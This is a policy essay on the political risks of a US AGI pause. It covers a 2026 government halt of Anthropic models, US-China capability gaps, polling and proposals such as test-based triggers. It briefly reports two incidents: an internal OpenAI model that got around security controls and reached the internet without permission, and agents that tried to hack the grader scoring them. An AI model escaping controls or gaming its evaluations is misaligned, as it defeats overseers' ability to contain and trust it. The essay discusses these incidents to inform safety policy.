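Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trump's own side. In late June the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that Trump had been right a year earlier to say that America would win the race by being pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the order showed that officials no longer cared about their own programme for exporting American AI.

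Foreign governments complained about dependence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An Austrian minister urged European Union countries to consider inviting Anthropic to set up there.

There is little evidence that China gained much from the order. Chinese models filled the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many AI models, but this was in the week that ended just after the order, and the models were popular mainly because they were cheap. The Chinese company Z.ai released its new model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, four days after the order, so it must have done most of the work before Trump acted. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought that some customers would keep Chinese models as a backup,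 but that no other country had enough chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider.

A product launch in the same week as the halt was enough for people to make the charge of losing to China, whether or not China gained anything from the halt. That timing is discouraging for a leader considering a pause.

The government gave way in stages, letting about 100 American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrawing the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test its models before release, set up teams to work on the government's security concerns, and report malicious activity, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Center for AI Safety and Bove, 2026). OpenAI got its wide release in July. It had objected to this kind of government control becoming the "long-term default", but Altman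 afterwards called the process "very productive".

It is hard to say how much the halt hurt Trump politically. Pressure from industry, experts, allies and a close adviser probably helped to shorten it, but Anthropic and the government had also agreed on a fix for the flaw, which gave officials a respectable reason to end it. Many critics objected more to the secrecy and unpredictability of the restrictions than to the delay. By September Trump was again presenting himself as the man keeping America ahead of China, with no sign that the events of June had embarrassed him. A year-long pause in development would give his opponents much more time and better evidence.

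Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the restrictions did not limit development. Trump therefore did not get the main benefit of a pause, which is time to make the next models safe, but he was still accused of helping China.

### Those who reject the charge

Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist and podcast host, thinks the race with China is an excuse for favouring technology companies. He calls their alliance with Trump "crony capitalism" and says a "technocratic elite" is threatening the jobs of the voters who elected Trump. He warns that these companies will be the first to abandon Trump when politics turns ugly.

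Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, worries about jobs, children and safety, and by September 2026 he was investigating AI's "existential risk". In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI and stop American companies from doing AI research in China. He and Bannon have long records of hostility to the Chinese government, so an endorsement of a pause from either would be more convincing than one from a politician who had always wanted better relations with Beijing.

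Bernie Sanders, from the left, makes some of the same points. He says AI will enrich a few billionaires at workers' expense. In October 2025 his Senate staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, but they used ChatGPT to produce the estimate, so it is weak evidence. His bill to ban superintelligence goes beyond jobs. It makes most sense if nobody can build such a system safely, in which case the country that builds one first gains nothing. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has called for a full pause on AI that improves itself.

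Their argument about jobs is incomplete because a Chinese model could replace an American worker as easily as an American model could. Slowing only American labs would therefore protect workers for a few months at best. Hawley's import ban would help address this problem, but Sanders would need either a similar ban or an agreement with China.

Lissner doubts that the China argument will persuade people who have lost jobs or face higher electricity bills. In late 2025 she met more than 300 Americans to discuss foreign policy and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Many accepted that AI made the country stronger but worried more about their families and towns. The participants were not a random sample, and nobody asked them to imagine that China was already ahead.

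### How far behind is China?

In January 2026 Hassabis estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. After the June shutdown Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in the first three months of 2027, which implies a lag of seven to ten months. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it would happen sooner, according to TechDefused's *The US restricted Fable 5 for security reasons*. Musk and Tang both run AI companies, so they have an interest in what they say about the gap.

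How far Chinese AI lags behind American AI depends on the task. Two security evaluations in June found that Chinese systems had caught up with the latest American models at finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 also came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. But Opus 4.8 was not the leading American model by then. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, so a Chinese company could match Opus 4.8 and still be well behind.

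People who think China has nearly caught up often cite how much its models are used. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity on one platform where price matters a lot, and they leave out the many large customers who buy directly from American labs. The article's stronger point is that the gap in model quality narrowed during three years of American export controls on chips.

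The United States still has far more computing power than China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called the shortage of advanced chips their main constraint. Huang says the restrictions have not slowed Chinese AI, but Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Chinese labs may have found ways to do more with fewer chips and still have advanced more slowly than they would have with plenty, which would help reconcile the two positions.

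Chinese labs may also depend partly on American progress. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has accused Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. If that kind of copying is important to Chinese labs, their progress would slow when American labs stopped releasing better models.

Suppose that American labs are six months ahead, stop all development and lose no ground in any other way. The table gives their lead at the end of the pause, in months of normal progress.

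| Length of the American pause | Chinese labs keep their normal pace | Chinese labs slow to half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US 3 months ahead | US 4.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | US 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | US 6 months behind | Level |

On these numbers, the charge is wrong about a pause of a few months and right about a unilateral pause of a year, unless Chinese labs slow down a lot. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of the American lead. If every new model required such a wait, the lead could disappear after two or three models unless China also waited or the United States widened the gap in some other way.

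Americans can at least test much of China's AI for themselves. In 1960 only a few officials had seen photographs of Soviet launch sites, but today anyone with the right computers can download a Chinese open-weight model and measure its performance. This would make it harder to invent an AI gap like the missile gap, though such tests reveal little about models that Chinese companies or the military keep private.

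### Is the Chinese government racing for AGI?

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek has named it as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence.

China's "AI Plus" programme, published in August 2025, set targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services and did not make AGI the national goal. China could be hiding an AGI project, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, but American politicians who describe a race to AGI between the two states have not shown that it is.

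China's aims in AI matter less for a unilateral pause than for a deal. Chinese companies could overtake paused American ones without any plan from Beijing, so a president who stops alone is open to the charge of losing to China whatever those aims are. But a government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories would give up less by agreeing to halt frontier development than one whose main goal is to reach the frontier first. China's government also has the means to enforce a halt on its own companies, since it already makes them register public AI services before launch.

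Nobody knows whether it would use them. The claim that China would never stop is a prediction about how its leaders would respond to an offer that Trump has not made.

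## Would American voters punish an AI pause?

In September 2026, while Trump was refusing to slow AI down, most Americans said in several polls that they wanted it to develop more slowly. Nearly half wanted to pause it outright, but many also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. A president who ordered a pause would probably begin with a good deal of public support, though how long it would last is much less clear.

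### How many people want a pause?

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but they may not want the government to stop it. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both parties said "too quickly", at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

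In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults the same month, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that the country should pause development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to keep building, even though Trump had just called the warnings about AI a hoax.

Other pollsters have found support for a stop ranging from 21% to 67%. The 67% comes from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The 21% comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) falls in between.

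| Poll | Sample | What people were choosing between | For stopping | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
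| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Pause development, or keep building because of the benefits | 48% | 40% of Trump voters, 28% of Harris voters |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% for stopping until safety can be evaluated | 47% for slowing down |

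Polls differ on support for a pause mostly because they offer different alternatives. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause and gave them no other policy to choose. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about the same ban twice, and support fell 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards.

News seems to have affected support for a ban much less than wording did. AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* reports a similar poll of 2,830 likely voters in January 2026, which described the ban as making more powerful systems illegal "for the time being". The ban got 62% when the alternative was no regulation and 22% when the alternative was safety standards, almost exactly the same as in June. Between the two polls, Anthropic announced a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it to the public.

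Most voters will also accept a pause if it is worded as a condition. In the June poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is a pause if taken literally. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the 82% is probably too high. The condition is also milder than the ban, because it would let companies build anything short of smarter-than-human AI.

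Opponents of a real pause would almost certainly offer rules instead, as Trump did when he said that "we can put guardrails", so the 21% is a warning for a president. But the other 79% wouldn't necessarily punish a president for a pause, since a voter who prefers safety standards may still tolerate one. Quinnipiac's respondents showed a similar preference. Only 30% chose to stop, but 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development down. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also describes wanting to slow development "but not stop it".

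### What happens when pollsters mention China?

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a race the country must win.

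*Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) seems to show the opposite. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people will choose against being careful, and someone can want careful development while expecting America to win. The same person could easily have answered 9 in the RAND survey and chosen the careful approach in the Fox News poll.

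Polls are more useful when they ask people to accept a trade-off. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most registered voters in an April 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them chose regulation than opposed it. These voters did care about the race, since a year earlier the firm had found majorities in favour of keeping the American lead and of slowing China's progress.

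In a Politico poll in September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents overall were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

Two other polls, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* and the Associated Press poll, measured how much the lead matters to people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the Associated Press poll's results on China.

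| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% said 6 or more |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if they potentially cede the lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
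| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk? | Split |
| Associated Press and NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important is competing with other countries like China? | Slightly under half said extremely or very |

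Support for caution seems to shrink as poll questions describe greater drawbacks. When Gallup mentioned only slower development as a drawback, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, and 9% wanted the fastest development possible. When Change Research mentioned a potential loss of the lead, a majority still favored rules. Politico described both slowing down and falling behind, and found no majority for caution. The polls used different samples at different times, so the pattern is only suggestive.

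An older poll measured the effect by asking the same people twice. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether the government should limit rapid AI development, then raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. More people still favored limits, but the China argument took up only a sentence or two of the questionnaire, and a presidential campaign would repeat it for months.

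The AI Policy Institute's January poll hints at the same thing, though less strongly. A bill to require safety tests had 76% support and 10% opposition when respondents were told that opponents disliked it for slowing innovation. A bill to reward voluntary tests had only 58% support and 23% opposition when respondents were told that opponents feared it would "let China get ahead". But the second bill also reduced AI companies' legal liability, which could have lowered support by itself.

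The lead in AI matters most to Republicans and older people. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important, as did 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so they have more influence on elections than their share of the population suggests. Polls differ on whether older people are also the most worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35, but the Associated Press found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

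### Would people prefer a pause that China matched?

Voters would probably be less likely to punish a pause if other countries joined it, since that would remove the main reason for hesitating. In 1957, most Americans supported stopping nuclear weapons tests only if other countries stopped too. The closest recent result on AI is a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME. It found that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible and beat China. The first option was attractive because it offered both safety and American power, but a negotiated pause would require the United States to accept limits too.

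A tougher test is a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to pick and attack targets without human control. In the summer of 2025 the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about such a treaty, after they had read arguments from both sides that experts had checked for balance. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that it could give America's enemies an advantage. Yet 74% favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties.

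This is encouraging for a president who wants a negotiated pause, because it shows that people can take the charge of falling behind seriously and still reject its conclusion. But support had fallen from 81% in 2024, and the proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban. It's also easier to give up a weapon than a technology that might cure diseases and make the country richer.

People surveyed for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) thought American dominance in AI was very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, but they preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI.

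The weak point is public distrust of China. In the older New Majority Project poll, 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Even if a president announced that China had agreed to stop, most Americans might expect it to cheat.

### Do people vote on AI?

So far, few American voters choose candidates based on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters said which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last. The result is more believable because the poll was for a new group that wants AI to be a bigger issue. In another September poll, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The two results are compatible because voters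 can like a candidate's position on AI but still vote based on the cost of living.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. Quinnipiac found that 42% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 29% the Republicans. The Associated Press found the parties almost level, at 23% and 21%, with 39% trusting neither. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably led many undecided people to name a party. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump handled AI.

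The AI industry nevertheless spent heavily. Leading the Future, the fund that had promised to oppose policies that would let China take the lead, had raised more than $75 million by June, WYSU (2026) reported. Much of its early money came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

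The safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, against $22 million by groups that wanted lighter regulation, according to a count by the news site Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). In July Public First Action announced another $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That money might matter more for a pause than any amount spent on Democrats, because a president needs people in both parties to defend the order.

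The two sides fought directly over only one primary. Alex Bores, the sponsor of the New York safety bill that Leading the Future had attacked, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat does not prove that voters will punish a politician for restraining AI, because the voters were Democrats in one district, they had other candidates to choose from, and Bores wanted safety rules, which are far more popular than a pause.

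The groups' win rates are even less informative. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and that Public First Action had won every race except Bores's. Both groups mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, and in Florida both helped Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

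In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Associated Press reported in Fortune that data centres had become prominent in major races as the election approached. But voters had ranked AI last of 13 issues two months before the election, so AI probably decided few votes.

Trump's party lost after he refused to slow AI down, but there is little reason to think the refusal caused the defeat. Five weeks before the election, a Quinnipiac poll put Trump's approval at 34% and had the Democrats ahead on health care, prices and the economy as well as AI. The polls and the primaries suggest that candidates could support AI safety in 2026 without hurting their chances. They are much weaker evidence about a pause, which most candidates were not proposing.

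### What would a halt cost the economy?

Voters might notice the economic cost of a pause before they noticed a Chinese lead. Share prices would probably fall on the day of the announcement, giving opponents a figure to use in advertisements by that evening, while a Chinese lead could take six months or more to appear.

As a rough illustration, if building data centres has raised American GDP by 0.3% and the stock market boom that came with it has added another 0.3%, a halt would put 0.6% of GDP at risk, or a little under $200 billion a year.

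That may seem small beside the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, which Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put at $650 billion in March. But much of the money for data centres goes on imports, such as chips from Asia, which add to other countries' GDP, so part of the loss from a halt would fall abroad.

If a pause wiped out the whole 0.6% in a single year, an economy that would have grown by 2% would grow by 1.4%. People would feel that, but it would not be a recession. American output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

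The damage could be smaller, because a pause would stop companies from training new models but not from running existing ones, so they would still need data centres to serve their customers. It could also be larger. Investors have paid high prices for AI companies because they expect much better AI, and a crash could reduce spending by more than the boom added, especially if companies that had borrowed to build could not repay their loans.

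In the earlier example, a pause benefited the leader if the chance of a disaster was above about 10%. If the pause were also certain to cause economic damage that cost the leader another 2 points of the vote, the expected loss from pausing would rise from 4 points to 6, and the threshold would rise to about 15%. If a crash cost the leader 10 points instead of 2, the threshold would be 34%.

Some voters would welcome a slowdown in the AI boom. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 41% worried about losing work or hours to AI. Unlike the shutdown of June 2026, a pause would leave today's chatbots running, so most people's daily use of AI would not change.

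### What if a pause had already cost the lead?

No electorate has faced a pause in AI development, let alone one that a rival used to get ahead, so respondents to all these polls were judging a hypothetical. The polls are good evidence that voters want safety rules and fair evidence that many would initially accept a pause. They can't show how people would vote if a Chinese model topped every ranking and an opponent blamed the president for it.

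Opinion can turn quickly under that kind of attack, as it did when support for SALT II fell by 29 points in five months. If support for a pause fell from Politico's 48% by even the 16 points seen in the New Majority Project poll, about a third of the country would back one. That is a rough guess, since the older poll asked about limits in general and mentioned China only as a possibility.

But many Americans already believe that China is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, though the best American models were still months ahead. A challenger could accuse the government of letting the United States fall behind without having to convince these people that China was ahead. Yet their belief in a Chinese lead hasn't made AI one of their main concerns, so the news that China had overtaken the United States during a pause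 might shock them less than it shocked Washington.

A pause would endanger a president mainly if AI became an issue that decides votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of voters base their vote on AI, and that a failed pause makes them split 70 to 30 against the president's party instead of evenly. The party's margin would fall by 2 points, which matters only in a close election. If a visible Chinese lead made 20% of voters base their vote on AI, the same split would reduce the margin by 8 points. Three-quarters of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll expected AI to become a more important political issue, and a pause would probably make it more important right away.

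Pollsters could get closer to an answer with an experiment. They could ask three randomly chosen groups whether they would re-elect a president who had paused AI for a year, telling one group that China had taken the lead, another that China had also paused, and the third that China had kept going and suffered a serious accident. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* called in 2019 for related research on how accurate information about the two countries' abilities affects opinion. Respondents would still be answering without having watched their savings fall or seen a year of attack advertisements.

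## What could make an AGI pause cheaper to order and easier to keep?

In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies published several plans for slowing AI down. None of the plans described here includes an immediate pause, but each would change how much a president risks by ordering one. A president could also limit that risk through the design of the pause, for example by giving it an end date or making it depend on what China does.

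### Building the brakes first

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The count later reached 1,324, and the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also backed the idea as a company, saying that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to slow it down (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

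A president could grant this request at almost no political risk. No lab would stop work, so China would gain nothing and opponents could not blame the president for losing the lead. The benefit would come later, if a president wanted a pause and had to tell Congress how to verify that China was complying. Kennedy had no good way to verify a ban on underground Soviet tests, so his treaty didn't ban them.

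But voters give little credit for preparation, as the research on floods showed, and these tools might sit unused for years. People who oppose a pause also have a reason to oppose the tools, since a president who has them is more likely to order one.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's November essay went further, though he still rejected a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wanted Congress to slow the labs down instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would require:

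- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models, and the government could block a release or the training itself if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
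- A much stronger model could not help to build later ones until a waiting period had passed. VandeHei and Allen put this at 60 to 90 days.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI improves across the whole industry.

The Commerce Department's June order cut off access to Anthropic's models but let development continue. The power to block training would close that gap. It would also make a halt look different, because a regulator would be refusing one model from one company, much as the FDA refuses a drug, and the president would not have to announce that America was stopping. Amodei wants a formal process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily, as critics often said they did in the June shutdown.

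This would only partly protect a president. Presidents choose the people who run agencies, and if a regulator blocked the best American model the same week a Chinese lab released a better one, opponents would blame the president anyway. The waiting period would offer more protection because it would apply to every lab after every large advance, so no official would have to decide anything. But its drawback would be easy to see, since a single wait could use up a third or more of the American lead.

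The labs have already tried small delays of their own. Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait and postponed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. These delays did no politician any political harm, but they are much shorter than the ones Amodei wants Congress to impose.

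Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different rule on the same day. It would limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence and require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. A president could present this as a condition for going ahead and avoid the word "pause". But there is no agreed measure of how far a system exceeds human intelligence, so the labs and the government would probably argue over every threshold.

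A president who slowed the labs down would also need to show what the extra time had achieved. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a president could defend the slowdown by publishing results as they came in, which would be easier than claiming credit for preventing a disaster.

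### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks objects to the November plan mainly because of its fixed costs. He argues that large labs can afford audits and resident evaluators but the many small companies that build custom models cannot, so the rules would protect the large labs from competition. Safety advocates reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

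That reply explains why a law might cover small companies but doesn't address the expense. A better answer is that Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so Congress could exempt a company that adapts a small model to process insurance claims. Sacks would still have a point if the threshold for a frontier model fell over time, or if the large labs helped to set it.

People on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside his own company.

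The charge can hurt a president even if it is wrong, because it gives voters a reason to disbelieve the warnings. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), Olson considers this distrust the critical barrier to oversight and says it extends to safety advocates from inside the industry. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own. A president with such experts could order a pause on their advice and keep some distance from Amodei and Altman.

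### Announcing the trigger in advance

A president could announce now that training will halt if a model fails a particular test, for example by escaping from a locked test system and hiding what it has done. If a model later failed, the president would be carrying out a rule announced before anyone knew whose model would fail, and opponents would have to explain why they had not objected earlier.

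Research on military threats suggests that voters accept this kind of excuse. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz asked Americans to judge an imaginary president who threatened to use force in a foreign crisis and then did not. They varied the president's party, the reaction of other politicians and whether the president cited new information as the reason. People disapproved of backing down, but less so when the president cited new information. The president's party made little difference.

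A failed safety test is also new information. Its advantage over the secret intelligence that presidents usually cite in a crisis is that other laboratories could repeat the test and publish their results.

But the imaginary president's new information was part of the story, so respondents had little reason to doubt that it existed. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether Fable 5 had a serious flaw, and voters had no way to judge. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments on how partisans respond to unwelcome facts. As its title indicates, evidence can persuade them, but less so in a hostile setting. A fight over whether to pause AI would be very hostile.

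The experiment also measured a different kind of political damage, the kind leaders suffer when they go back on their word. *Is There a Trump Effect?* notes that people in both parties consistently disapprove of leaders who put the country's credibility at risk. A failed test could explain why a president who had promised to win the AI race changed course. But a year later, voters would be asking why China was ahead, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would still accept the failed test as an answer.

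The main weakness of a trigger is the test. When OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, they also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them, according to Amodei. A model that can hack its grader might pass a test it should have failed. A president who did not want to pause could also avoid running the test, or quietly change the pass mark.

Still, announcing the trigger makes it riskier for a president to ignore a bad result. If the president let training continue after a model failed a published test, and a disaster followed, everyone would know about the warning.

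### Setting an end date

If a pause has a fixed end date, a president can let it lapse without admitting to a mistake, as Eisenhower could have done in 1959. The end date also limits how much time the rival has to take the lead. A 90-day pause that began ten months before an election would end long before most people voted.

The labs and the Chinese government would also know the date. A lab could spend the 90 days designing its next training run and start it on day 91. If the danger remained, the president would have to extend the pause, and each extension would be a new decision for opponents to attack. Congress could avoid this by having the pause continue until outside testers reported the problem fixed. But the president would then lose the reassurance of a known end date, and the testers might take far longer than anyone expected. Officials expected to lift the pause on virus research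 within a year, but it lasted more than three.

### Making it depend on China

If an American pause lasted only while China also stopped, the charge that the United States was falling behind would be much weaker. But China could then end the American pause at any time by starting again. Even a false report of a Chinese restart could end it, much as mistaken earthquake estimates damaged the test ban talks in 1959.

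The Chinese government has called for cooperation on AI safety but does not seem to have offered to slow down. Chinese officials first responded to the idea by attacking Amodei's September plan (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), which combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls, including a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He did not say whether China would accept a slower pace. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes only his general call for all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development.

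The hostility is understandable, because under Amodei's plan both countries would slow down but only China would go short of chips. The chip controls help to sell the plan to American hawks, as side payments helped to sell arms treaties. But Carter and Obama funded those payments from the American budget, whereas China would bear much of the cost of the chip controls. Dropping the controls might make an agreement acceptable to China but impossible to get through the Senate.

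Xi Jinping was more conciliatory than his spokesman. He came to Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. He also said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The day after the White House announced the channel, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

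Much the same thing happened on November 19, when Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. Xi urged the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks together, but Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

At both meetings, the American president turned down closer cooperation. But Xi risked little by asking for it, because a country can favour safety and human control and still train models as fast as it can. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Xi could probably sign it without delaying any Chinese models.

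A future president could find out more by offering China a short joint pause with a fixed end date. If China refused, the president would at least have shown voters that China was unwilling to stop. Kennedy got some of that benefit in 1961 when the Soviet Union rejected his offer to ban atmospheric nuclear tests.

### Passing a law with both parties

If members of both parties had voted for a pause, neither party's candidate could easily campaign against it, and a new president could not cancel it alone. A law that requires a pause when certain things happen spreads the blame among everyone who voted for it, while a law that only allows the president to order a pause leaves the president to take the blame. Members of Congress have good reason to prefer leaving the decision to the president, because they can then criticise either choice.

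Lawmakers looking for votes in both parties also tend to drop the strictest measures. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted an AI bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

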